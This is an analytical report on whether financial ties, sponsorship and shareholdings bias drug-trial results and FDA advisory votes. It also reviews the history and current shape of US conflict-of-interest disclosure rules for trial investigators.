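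Doctors often rely on meta-analyses, which pool several trials, so it also matters whether conflicted trials change the pooled result. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, recalculated Cochrane meta-analyses after removing trials that had company funding or authors with financial ties. The conclusion about effectiveness changed in five of 38 meta-analyses (13%). (The paper's text has 48, but the percentage and subgroups fit 38.) Four of the five went from statistically significant to non-significant, which can happen just because fewer patients remain. The conclusion changed in one of the nine meta-analyses where the only conflict was an author's personal tie.

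### The same drugs under different sponsors

Companies may pay to test drugs that are better to begin with, which makes it hard to judge the effect of funding by comparing trials of different drugs. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same pairs of drugs. For example, in trials comparing the antidepressant Effexor with Prozac between 1993 and the late 2000s, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding.

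Seventeen trials of one pair could easily mislead, so Oostrom assembled 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The antidepressant paroxetine illustrates her method. In trials that involved its maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker, 25% improved on paroxetine and 23% on a placebo, an advantage of 2 points. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was therefore 14 points larger in the trials that involved its maker.

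Across all the drug pairs, Oostrom found that the average treatment beat the placebo or the least effective alternative by 0.35 standard deviations. A drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations greater when its own maker was involved, about half of that average. On average, 24% of drugs showed a statistically significant advantage, and a sponsored drug was 10 percentage points more likely to show one.

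The gap was larger, at 0.25, when she compared only trials with company funding on both sides, where the same drug might be the sponsor's own in one trial and a rival's in another. This would be expected if each company's trials favoured its own product. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The gap also fell from 0.22 to about 0.07 in trials published after 2005, when leading journals began to require advance registration, so the overall figure probably overstates the problem in newer trials.

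Oostrom's estimates held up when she adjusted for the drug's age, the dose, the length of the trial and the patients' characteristics. Her adjusted estimates are much better evidence about sponsorship than a raw comparison of company-funded trials with others, although the trials could still have differed in ways she could not measure.

However, she defined sponsorship broadly, counting a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial or if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it. Only 7% of the treatment groups counted as sponsored because of declared conflicts alone, and leaving those conflicts out of the definition lowered the estimate slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The result is therefore mainly about company involvement and does not isolate the effect of personal payments or shares.

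### How much is established about funding, ties and equity

The unadjusted results are easier to compare as percentages, with the ratio of the percentages beside the odds ratio:

| Comparison | Favourable with it | Favourable without it | Ratio of percentages | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal investigator's tie (Ahn and colleagues) | 78% | 52% | 1.49 | 3.23 |
| Corresponding author's tie (Rattinger and Bero) | 85% | 57% | 1.48 | 4.12 |
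| Any author's declared tie (Aneja and colleagues) | 60.5% | 59.5% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Any author's stock (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado) | 75% | 40% | 1.87 | 4.54 |
| Company funding instead of non-profit (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado) | 63% | 38% | 1.65 | 2.74 |

The association between company funding and favourable results is well established. It appears in a review of dozens of papers and in trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, though its size varies by field and period. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 is a better guide to the typical size than the 1.65 in the table, which comes from three journals.

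In the two 2017 studies, personal ties or stock predicted favourable results better than funding did when the researchers analysed them together. Funding may still bias results. A company that funds a trial also tends to hire or pay the trial's authors, so some of the apparent effect of those ties may come from the company's involvement in the trial.

Personal financial ties in general are probably associated with favourable results in company-funded drug trials, though not universally. Ahn's adjusted estimate is the best evidence for this, but the cardiovascular trials are a serious exception. Whether ties predict favourable results in trials without company funding is still unknown.

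There is much less evidence on equity. One study found a strong association between stockholding and favourable results, based on 81 trials with a stockholding author. Later studies do not seem to have repeated the comparison, and still tend to treat all conflicts alike. For instance, Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2026) set out to compare 178 hand-surgery trials by whether their authors had declared a conflict.

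None of these studies measured how much an investigator stood to gain. A company scientist with a few hundred shares counted the same as a founder who owned 30%, and trials led by founders are probably too rare in leading journals to have affected the averages much. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of stakes like Tseng's in Spectra or Wilson's in Genovo. A better study would record the size of each holding and whether the holder had any control over the trial, and test whether favourable results become more common as the stake grows.

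## Bias, expertise or selection: what explains the association

Most comparisons of published trials find more positive results when an investigator has a financial tie to the manufacturer. Critics of the industry see this as a sign of bias. Others answer that companies hire the best investigators and test the most promising drugs, so their trials should succeed more often.

### The sceptics' case

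Thomas Stossel, a Harvard blood specialist, argued with several co-authors that critics had never shown that industry ties did more harm than good. In three 2015 essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum warned that moral outrage about money could deprive medicine of useful expertise. The American Council on Science and Health defended industry-funded research in a 2008 report. The council took money from drug, food and chemical companies, so it had an interest in the question, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

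Expertise may explain the association, since a company that wants a good trial looks for the people who know the disease best. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, FDA staff and former advisers generally agreed that the agency and the industry wanted the same leading experts. An expert may also run a better trial, because she is more likely to choose the right dose and patients and so less likely to miss a real benefit.

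An inventor with shares has usually seen years of laboratory results before the first patient enrols, so her confidence may be justified. Companies also tend to drop weak candidates early. *Primary outcome switching among drug trials* (Jones, Misemer and colleagues, 2018) re-examined nearly all the trials in Ahn's sample and found that 62% of those with financial ties were phase 3, compared with 34% of those without. Trials with ties were also much larger, and 35% had at least 500 participants, compared with 10% of the others.

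The sceptics' last complaint is that critics recycle a few scandals. Reason lists four, and two of them, the Tseng and Gelsinger cases, involve investigators with shares. In the third, Betty Dong of the University of California at San Francisco signed a $250,000 contract in 1987 to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. She found no difference, and the manufacturer, Boots, threatened to sue if she published. In the fourth, the Canadian researcher Nancy Olivieri came to believe that Apotex's drug deferiprone damaged the liver, and Apotex threatened to sue her too. Reason says that more than 50 later studies found that most patients responded well to deferiprone. Olivieri may have been wrong, although a drug that helps most patients can still damage the liver in some.

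Dong and Olivieri were in conflict with the companies that paid for their research, so their cases are evidence of how companies can suppress negative results. Reason argues that such suppression backfires, because Boots later agreed to pay up to $177 million to settle lawsuits. But Boots feared losing a $1.4 billion sale of the company. If delaying publication saved the sale, the settlements cost at most about 13% of the sale price.

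The small number of known scandals is also poor evidence that bias is rare. The Genovo papers became public through a lawsuit and the Infuse emails through a Senate investigation, and most trials never face either.

Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, former senior editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied to Rosenbaum in the *BMJ*. They pointed out that judges must step aside from cases in which they could gain financially, because nobody can easily tell whether the money has affected their judgment. This is a good argument for a rule, but it doesn't explain why the trials have different results.

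Ahn's team answered the argument from expertise more directly, writing in a paper TCTMD quotes that companies unsurprisingly seek out experts, but that this does not explain why the results are positive. They dismissed expertise too quickly, because experts who run better trials of drugs that work would get more positive results, so the explanations need to be tested separately.

### An odds ratio of 3 from selection alone

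Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies start with 320 drugs, half of which work. Early tests let them discard 120 of the 160 that don't. Investigators with ties then run trials of the remaining 200, of which 160 (80%) work. Investigators without ties test 200 other drugs, of which 100 (50%) work.

Selection alone can produce an association between financial ties and positive results. Suppose that investigators with ties and investigators without them each run 200 trials, and that all of them are honest and equally skilled. The drug works in 160 of the first group's trials and 100 of the second's. If a trial is positive 90% of the time when the drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, investigators with ties get 146 positive trials (144 + 2) and the others get 95 (90 + 5). The odds of a positive trial are 146 to 54 in the first group and 95 to 105 in the second, which gives an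 odds ratio of 2.99.

Biased conduct could produce the same ratio. Suppose instead that half the drugs in each group work, so honest trials would give 95 positives in each, but that investigators with ties turn 51 of their negative trials into positive ones by switching outcomes or choosing a favorable analysis.

| Invented scenario | Positive with ties | Positive without ties | Odds ratio | Positive trials with ties whose drug doesn't work |
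| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better drugs, honest trials | 146 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 2.99 | 2 of 146 (1%) |
| Equal drugs, biased trials | 146 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 2.99 | About 51 of 146 (35%) |

If selection explains the association, positive results from investigators with ties should hold up in later independent trials at least as often as those from investigators without ties; if bias explains it, they should hold up less often. Tseng's ointment failed, but one drug can't show which explanation is more common.

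One indirect test is to compare trials of the same phase. If the association arose because company trials come late in a drug's development, it should shrink in that comparison. It barely shrank when Ahn and colleagues adjusted for phase and other features, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But two phase 3 trials can test drugs with very different prospects, and the adjusted estimate was imprecise.

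Oostrom's study is a stronger test because she compared the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Drugs did better when their own makers were involved, and picking better drugs can't explain that. But her result is mainly about company involvement, so it doesn't show how much selection contributes to the association with investigators' personal financial ties.

### Missing negative trials

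Publication bias would create the association if investigators with ties left a larger share of their negative trials unpublished than investigators without ties did. If both groups published all their positive trials and the same share of their negative ones, the odds of a positive result would rise by the same factor in each group, so the odds ratio would not change.

Publication bias alone could produce Ahn's unadjusted ratio of 3.23 if negative trials without ties were 3.23 times as likely to be published as negative trials with ties. For example, 80% of those without ties might be published, compared with 25% of those with ties. A gap that large seems unlikely. If the figures were 80% and 60%, publication bias would account for part of the association, and the underlying ratio would be about 2.4.

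Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which registered trials with industry sponsors were less likely to be published than other registered trials. However, companies post their results in registries much more often than academics do, so a negative result can be public without appearing in a journal. Ahn's sample came entirely from journals, so it would have excluded such results.

Salomeh Keyhani, senior author on Ahn's study, told TCTMD that the distribution of ties in unpublished studies is "unknown and unknowable". That is too pessimistic for recent American trials. Registries often name the lead investigator, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016) describes a federal database of company payments to physicians. Researchers could start with registered trials, look up the investigators' payments and see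 whose trials were never published.

### Switched outcomes

Biased conduct should leave traces in the trial reports. One possible trace is a change in the primary outcome, the trial's main measure of success, between the registry and the published paper. Jones and colleagues looked for such changes in 192 trials. Two reviewers who did not know which trials had financial ties compared each published primary outcome with the one registered within 90 days of the start of enrolment.

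| | With ties | Without ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 130 | 62 |
| Registered a clear primary outcome in time | 81 (62%) | 22 (35%) |
| Published the same primary outcome | 62 (48%) | 14 (23%) |
| Published a different primary outcome | 19 | 8 |
| The change favoured a statistically significant result | 12 | 2 |

Trials with ties more often reported the outcome they had registered. After adjustment for start date and size, the odds ratio for a matching outcome was 2.12, just short of statistical significance (0.998 to 4.50). Among the trials that had registered a clear outcome in time, 23% of those with ties switched it, compared with 36% of those without.

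However, when trials with ties changed their outcome, 12 of 19 changes (63%) favoured a significant result, compared with two of eight (25%) in trials without ties. The numbers are small, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Even on the worst assumptions, these switches can't account for the whole association. Only 12 positive trials had a change that made a published outcome newly significant. If all 12 had ties and would otherwise have been negative, the odds ratio for a positive result in this sample would fall from about 3.1 to 1.9. But the check only works for trials with a clear early registration, and 89 of the 192 had none. Investigators in some of those trials could have switched outcomes without leaving a trace.

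Other studies disagree about whether company funding is associated with more outcome switching. In cancer trials, *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found that authors' conflicts of interest did not clearly predict switching (adjusted odds ratio 1.22, 0.41 to 3.65), and that trials with for-profit funding switched much less often than those with non-profit funding (0.22, 0.07 to 0.74). In diabetes trials, *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the odds of a significant change to the registered outcome were 1.76 times as high with industry funding, and 2.63 times as high for changes made after the study ended.

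The diabetes study counted changes to public registry entries. A company that carefully updates its entries could therefore look worse than an academic who never updates his but publishes something different from what he registered. This explanation is weaker for changes made after a study ended, when the results may already be known.

### Conclusions that outrun results

Another sign of bias is a conclusion that is more favorable to the product than the results are. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016) looked for this in 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. In 22 of the reviews, at least one author had a financial tie to the food industry, and 13 of those reviews did not disclose it.

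The conclusions favoured the drinks in 18 of the 22 reviews with conflicted authors (82%) and in one of the nine without (11%). (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as four of nine, but only one of nine fits its table and its risk ratio of 7.36.) The four conflicted reviews with unfavourable conclusions all had funding from competitors, such as the sugar industry, so their conclusions also matched their funders' interests.

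In 19 reviews, the results were clear enough to compare with the conclusions. Five of the 11 reviews by authors with conflicts of interest had favourable conclusions despite unfavourable results, compared with none of the eight by other authors. The industry had not funded any of the five, so sponsorship of the reviews can't explain the mismatch.

The scoring weakens this evidence. Mandrioli and colleagues counted mixed results as unfavourable and an inconclusive verdict as favourable, so a review that accurately reported mixed evidence and called it inconclusive would count as having a mismatch between its results and its conclusion. They also counted a conclusion as favourable if it blamed a link with weight gain on poor study design. Such a conclusion can be good science, because people who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks. But the same scoring applied to reviews by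 authors without conflicts of interest, and none of those had a mismatch.

The study covered literature reviews, and their authors' ties ranged from travel costs to employment, so it provides little evidence about trial investigators who own shares. It does suggest that authors with ties are more willing to explain away unfavorable findings. The Cochrane review of company-funded studies found a similar but smaller mismatch between results and conclusions.

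A trial can favour the product by design, for example through a weak comparator. Neither checking registries nor comparing results with conclusions can detect this, and Jones and colleagues could not test for it.

### Votes on the same drug

When a drug is hard to judge, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to vote before it decides. All the members judge the same drug on the same evidence, so neither the quality of the drug nor trials missing from the evidence can explain why members with financial ties vote differently from those without.

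Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, the odds of a vote for the sponsor were:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| A seat on an advisory board, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 0.005 |

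If members with no ties vote for the sponsor half the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that members tied only to the sponsor do so about 60% of the time. Members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, not in a competitor, also tended to vote more favourably, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. In AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, Pham-Kanter says that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the rate of voting for the sponsor from 50% to 85%.

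The comparison between exclusive and multiple ties tests the expertise explanation. Experts sought by several companies are presumably at least as good as those sought by one. If expertise made members favour new drugs, members with several ties should have been at least as favourable as those with exclusive ties, but their votes were close to those of members with no ties. Financial interest explains this pattern better, because a member tied to several competing companies has less to gain from any one of them.

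The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the p-values shows that they could easily differ by chance. The advisory board result does stand out, even with a range of about 1.6 to 15, but companies may invite people onto their boards because those people already like the drug. Their favorable view would then have come before the money, and the same could be true of the investigators a company hires for its trials.

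The sceptics are right that experts have more ties. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) studied 124 committee members, 32 of whom had waivers that let them take part despite a conflict of interest. It scored each member's expertise from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures: total years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications and how often other researchers cited them. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31.

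The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the index measures seniority and output more than knowledge of a particular drug. Working with companies may also add to a researcher's publications. Expertise was unrelated to the size of the financial interest, which had a median of only $14,500. The study did not look at votes, so it shows that experts attract ties but not that expertise makes them vote favourably.

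The same study named 70 possible replacements for 17 members with waivers, and the replacements were on average at least as expert. Many of them would have needed waivers too, and Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of a committee without conflicts speculative. Consumer groups replied that 30 of the 70 had reported no conflicts and that finding all 70 had taken 88 hours of staff time, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Nobody had asked the 30 whether they were willing to serve.

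Other studies of votes reached different conclusions. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that members tended to vote in their own financial interest. It also describes an earlier study by Lurie and colleagues, in which removing the conflicted members would not have changed the outcome of any of 76 meetings.

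*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one. When Congress in effect excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. The increase may reflect better drugs coming before the committees in those years. But if less expert members are more likely to vote for approval, the greater expertise of conflicted members would not explain a link between conflicts and favourable votes.

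The link between financial conflicts and support for a drug is much clearer among public speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings than among committee members. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes, but speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA screens committee members, while speakers choose to come, and people who like a drug are probably more likely both to have a tie to its maker and to testify for it.

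*Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that the current administration has cancelled almost all the committee meetings, so new votes may be scarce.

### What would separate the explanations

Expertise seems the weakest of the innocent explanations. Experts have more ties to companies, but there is little evidence that expertise makes their conclusions more favourable. The selection of promising drugs is more plausible and could in principle produce the whole association, but it can't explain why the same drug does better when its maker is involved. Selective publication probably contributes to the association. Outcome switching seems to contribute little where it can be checked.

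Biased trial design could still explain the association, and so could companies hiring investigators who already believe in the drug, but hardly anyone has tested either explanation. These studies also don't rule out that ties may partly be a marker of the company's control over a trial, as Andreas Lundh and Lisa Bero suggested in an editorial on Ahn's study.

Comparing investigators within the same trial would be a practical next step. Large trials often run at dozens of hospitals under a single protocol, and only some of the local investigators may own shares in the sponsor. If the drug's advantage is larger at the shareholders' hospitals, or if shareholders attribute fewer adverse events to it, neither a better drug nor a missing trial can explain the difference. Shareholders might still work at better hospitals or treat different patients, so the analysis would have to adjust for that.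 The comparison would also miss bias in the trial's design, which all the hospitals share.

*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) proposes a statistical model of committee votes that estimates each member's skill and bias separately. A skilled member should vote for good drugs and against bad ones, while a biased member leans towards the sponsor in both cases.

In the cleanest design, the organisers would find two equally qualified investigators for each new drug, one with shares and one without, and draw lots to decide who designs and leads the trial. They would publish every result, and a larger independent trial would then show which positive results were true. If the real gap is as wide as in Ahn's sample (78% against 52%), about 50 trials in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a gap of five percentage points with the same probability would take more than 1,500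 in each.

Few companies would agree to have investigators chosen at random to run their trials. An easier study would ask investigators with and without equity in a company to each write a protocol for testing the same drug from that company. Experts who did not know who had written each protocol could then judge whether the shareholders had chosen weaker comparators or outcomes more likely to favor the drug.

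## US rules on trial investigators' shareholdings

No general US rule bars an investigator from owning shares in the company whose product she tests. Federal rules require her to disclose the shares and mostly leave others to decide what to do about them. NIH proposed a ban in 1989, but the government withdrew it after three and a half months.

### The t-PA trials and the failed ban

Genentech, a Californian biotechnology company, made t-PA, a drug that dissolves the clot that causes a heart attack. NIH paid for trials comparing it with streptokinase, an older and much cheaper drug. In one of these trials, reported in 1985, t-PA reopened about twice as many blocked arteries as streptokinase.

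A House subcommittee chaired by Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, alleged that two members of the NIH committee overseeing the trials held Genentech stock and options, according to Pink Sheet. George Galasso, an NIH official, told Van Brunt that a footnote in an NIH-funded paper disclosed that 60% of the authors had stock in the company. He would not name the drug, but BioWorld identified it as t-PA. Galasso thought the authors were right to declare their shares, but he worried that a doctor in Iowa would now wait for somebody else to test the drug, which would waste public money.

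The blood specialist Victor Marder told the subcommittee that even a biased investigator could not have changed the data. But bias could still affect the choice of what to measure. Reopening an artery should save lives, but showing that a drug reopens arteries doesn't prove that it saves lives. Two large trials in the following years found no fewer deaths with t-PA than with streptokinase.

In June 1989 NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, told the subcommittee that the agency would hold a meeting on conflicts of interest, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NIH to Draft Researchers' Code of Ethics*. On 15 September NIH published its *Request for Comment on Proposed Guidelines for Policies on Conflict of Interest* (1989). The guidelines would have required grant recipients to disclose their holdings and sell any stock in companies whose products they tested, according to Multinational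 Monitor's *Corrupting Science* (1989).

The proposal covered far more than clinical trials. Mervis reports in *NIH Rebuffed Rethinks New Ethics Regulations* that Wyngaarden, who had left NIH by then, had expected guidelines for university scientists running trials and was "astounded". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Researchers Attack Conflict-of-Interest Rules* (1989) that academic researchers said the rules would delay new drugs. Many also feared that the United States would lose its competitive edge in biomedicine, according to the same newspaper's *Conflict Rules for Scientists Are Scrapped* (1989). NIH received more than 700 letters, most of them critical.

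On 29 December Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told NIH to start again. He did not want to impose burdens that might be "unnecessary or counterproductive".

A ban limited to clinical trials would probably have failed too. White House officials said the administration was unlikely to accept anything beyond disclosure, even for scientists evaluating a company's product, according to Mervis's *NIH Guidelines Could Face a Veto From White House*. Pink Sheet reported that NIH's second draft let institutions set and enforce the rules. A later draft, described in Reppert's *NIH Conflict-Of-Interest Regs Impending*, still made universities responsible for nearly all the enforcement.

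### Trials that banned shares themselves

Some investigators had already adopted their own ban. The NIH-funded Post-CABG trial tested whether a cholesterol drug and a blood thinner would keep grafts open after heart bypass surgery. In 1989, Bernadine Healy and her fellow investigators announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they would hold no stock or options in the companies whose drugs they were testing until they had published the results. Healy became director of NIH in 1991.

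The Fracture Intervention Trial, which tested a Merck drug at 16 sites, barred its investigators and their immediate families from owning Merck stock, even though the trial received Merck funding. Its guidelines, attached to Wolfe's *Statement of Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D* (1993), allowed mutual funds that included Merck and exempted Merck's own employees.

GUSTO, a much larger trial with about 41,000 patients, compared t-PA with streptokinase again, and Genentech was one of its sponsors. The principal investigator at every site had to confirm in writing that they held no equity in any of the sponsors, as Topol, Armstrong and colleagues (1992) explain in *Confronting the Issues of Patient Safety and Investigator Conflict of Interest*. The results, published in 1993, showed that 6.3% of patients given t-PA had died within 30 days, compared with 7.3% of those given streptokinase.

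Investigators without shares also found in favour of t-PA, although Genentech had helped to pay for the trial and the doctors gave the drug faster than in earlier studies. The result makes it less likely that the earlier investigators' shares had led them to back a worthless drug. It also shows that a ban on shareholdings does not have to prevent a very large trial. But a founder may find it harder to comply with a ban, because shares in a private company may have no buyer, while a doctor can sell stock in Genentech or Merck in a day.

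### Publicly funded research

The first binding federal rule was *Objectivity in Research* (1995), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It applied to research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Investigators had to disclose an equity stake if it was worth more than $10,000 or made up more than 5% of the company. HHS doubled the draft's $5,000 limit after many commenters called it too low, citing the experience of California's state universities, where stakes of up to $10,000 had raised no concerns.

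HHS declined to set a separate threshold for private companies because doing so would have complicated the rule. As a result, a founder's stake could fall below both limits even though a successful trial could make it worth millions. For example, if a start-up is valued at $400,000, a 2% stake is worth $8,000.

HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) requires investigators to disclose any equity they hold in a private company. For a listed company, they must add the value of their shares to whatever the company has paid them in the past 12 months and disclose the holding if the total exceeds $5,000.

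Under the 1995 rule, investigators judged for themselves which of their interests the research might affect. The 2011 rule requires them to disclose every significant interest related to their work for the institution, and the institution decides which ones are relevant to the research.

To justify tightening the rule, HHS cited surveys showing that the share of academic researchers with ties to industry rose from 28% in 1996 to 52.8% in 2007, as well as press reports of alleged bias among publicly funded researchers. HHS conceded that research on the harm done by financial conflicts was limited, but said it had always intended the rules to prevent bias without waiting for proof of it.

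The current text in the eCFR defines a financial conflict of interest as a stake that could "directly and significantly" affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If the institution finds one, it must draw up a management plan before it spends any of the grant. The plan may require the investigator to sell her shares, or it may rely on disclosure to participants or an independent monitor.

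The institution must report the conflict to the funder and make the details of senior researchers' conflicts available to the public. It can give values above $100,000 in bands of $50,000. Stanford's old disclosure form would not provide enough information for that report, because its top band was "over $100,000", which is where Schatzberg's shares, worth millions of dollars, were listed.

If the institution fails to manage a conflict, the funder can suspend the grant. After such a failure in a clinical trial, the investigator must disclose the conflict whenever she presents the results and ask for an addendum to earlier presentations.

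### Applications to the FDA

The FDA had no rule on investigators' shareholdings until the late 1990s. In 1991 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services warned that a company had invited about 125 doctors to invest in it, and that at least 100 of them were testing its devices. No regulation prevented this. When the drug industry's trade association surveyed its members in 1993, none of those that replied required investigators to disclose their finances.

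That year the FDA considered asking companies to certify that no investigator owned more than 5% of the sponsor. Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted the limit to be zero. He recalled a contact lens company that had paid its investigators in stock around 1970. Those investigators were among the most optimistic about the lens, while doctors who used it later seemed to report more adverse reactions. That fits his view that the stock had biased them, though wider use also reveals more problems.

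The FDA's 1998 rule, *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (eCFR), requires a company seeking approval to disclose any equity that an investigator holds in a private sponsor, and any holding above $50,000 in a listed one. It sets no upper limit on holdings. The company must also disclose the investigator's patents in the product, payments that depend on the result, and other payments above $25,000, such as consulting retainers. The rule counts the holdings of spouses and dependent children, and covers the study and the following year.

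| | Public funding, 1995 rule | Public funding, current rule | FDA applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of shares in a listed company | Over $10,000 or over 5% | Over $5,000, including recent payments | Over $50,000 |
| Disclosure of shares in a private company | Over $10,000 or over 5% | Any | Any |
| Who decides what to do | The institution, with the funder able to intervene | The institution, with the funder able to intervene | The FDA |

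The FDA judges whether an investigator's shareholding makes the trial data unreliable. It can consider how much value the stake would gain from approval, and whether blinding, objective outcomes or a large number of other investigators limited the risk of bias. If it has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask for a new analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

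The FDA can use these powers only after participants have taken the risk, because it receives the disclosure with the marketing application. The rule also generally excludes phase 1 safety trials, such as the one in which Jesse Gelsinger died, so it would probably not have covered that trial even if the product had reached the FDA for approval.

### A founder with 2% of a private company

Suppose a university scientist owns 2% of a private company worth $20 million, a stake of $400,000. She leads a late-stage trial of the company's only drug and examines the participants herself. NIH funds the trial through a grant to her university.

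Under the public funding rule, an investigator who owns shares in the company whose product she is testing must tell her university about them by the time it applies for the grant. If the trial could multiply the value of her stake or wipe it out, the university would almost certainly find a conflict. It could then make her sell the shares or hand the trial to a colleague. It could also let her keep both, if she told participants about the stake and an independent monitor checked her work.

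When the company later applies for approval, it must report the investigator's stake to the FDA and describe any steps taken to limit bias. The FDA could accept the data as they are, particularly if the trial was blinded and most of the other investigators held no shares.

A university investigator who owns shares in the company whose product she tests would have less to disclose if she left to work for that company. The FDA rule requires the company to identify investigators who are its employees, but not to report their holdings. If NIH gave the grant to the company instead of the university, the public funding rule would not count her shares either, because it excludes an investigator's stake in her own institution when that institution is a business.

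In 1995 HHS limited this exclusion to companies applying under a small-business programme, whose owners it thought were obvious from the application. It refused to extend the exclusion to every for-profit applicant because an owner's stake could conflict with her duties as an investigator. The current text covers all for-profit applicants. A reviewer can guess that a founder employed by her own company owns part of it, but neither rule requires the company to disclose how much.

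### Harvard and the medical colleges

Universities can set stricter limits. Harvard Medical School's 1990 policy, adopted after the Tseng case, capped what a researcher could own in a company whose technology she was studying. By 2000 the limits were $20,000 of publicly traded stock and $10,000 a year in fees, according to Harvard Magazine's *Medical Ethics Revisited*. The founder in the example would have had to give up either her shares or her trial, unless Harvard made an exception.

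Harvard Medical School collected disclosures from more than 10,000 affiliates, and The Harvard Crimson reported in the early 1990s that 16 doctors were under review. Mary Ellen Avery, a Harvard paediatrician, told the newspaper that the FDA already banned doctors from owning stock in companies whose drugs they were studying. The FDA had no such ban, and if a leading researcher believed it did, many patients probably did too.

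Harvard considered loosening its limits in the late 1990s, partly because it feared losing talented researchers. Its dean, Joseph Martin, dropped the idea in May 2000, shortly after serving on the panel that reviewed Penn's gene therapy institute.

In 2001, the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that institutions bar anyone with a significant financial interest in a study from conducting it on human participants, unless the investigator shows compelling circumstances, such as unique expertise. This reverses the burden in the federal rules, under which an investigator may continue unless the institution decides otherwise. The recommendation is not binding, and each institution decides what counts as compelling.

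### Protocols and published reports

Two international checklists for randomised trials, both updated in 2025, cover disclosure at different stages. Under SPIRIT, trial protocols should disclose the financial and other conflicts of interest of the principal investigators and steering committee, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues set out. Protocols should also disclose conflicts on the data monitoring committee. Under CONSORT, published trial reports should disclose every author's conflicts.

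The SPIRIT item is more useful for prevention, because an ethics committee can still object to a shareholder's choice of comparator before the trial starts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that authors report any steps taken to keep a conflict from influencing the trial. Neither checklist discourages investigators from holding shares.

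### How well disclosure works

In January 2009 the HHS Inspector General published a review of the financial disclosures in marketing applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Only 1% of the clinical investigators had disclosed a financial interest. Financial information was missing from 42% of the applications, and for 31% the FDA had not documented any review of it. In 20% of the applications with a disclosed interest, neither the FDA nor the company had acted on it.

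The 1% figure could be low even if investigators weren't hiding shares, because most of them were probably local doctors enrolling a few patients each, and the rule excludes company employees. The principal investigators in Ahn's sample, 10% of whom held stock, were lead authors on papers in major journals. Still, the FDA could not have known whether 1% was accurate, because so many applications were incomplete. The Inspector General recommended collecting the information before trials begin, but the FDA disagreed.

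Disclosure in journals is also unreliable. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of studies that compared authors' declarations with payment databases. In the median study, 81% of authors made declarations that did not match the database. Many of the mismatches may be trivial, since the databases include small payments, but readers cannot tell which.

Outside enforcement seems to improve compliance. Rochon, Sekeres and colleagues (2011) surveyed 732 investigators in Canada for *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials*. Of those with signed trial contracts, 82% said that their institution or ethics board had reviewed all their contracts. Only 38% of investigators said they had always had access to the data from all sites, which journals recommended but nobody enforced.

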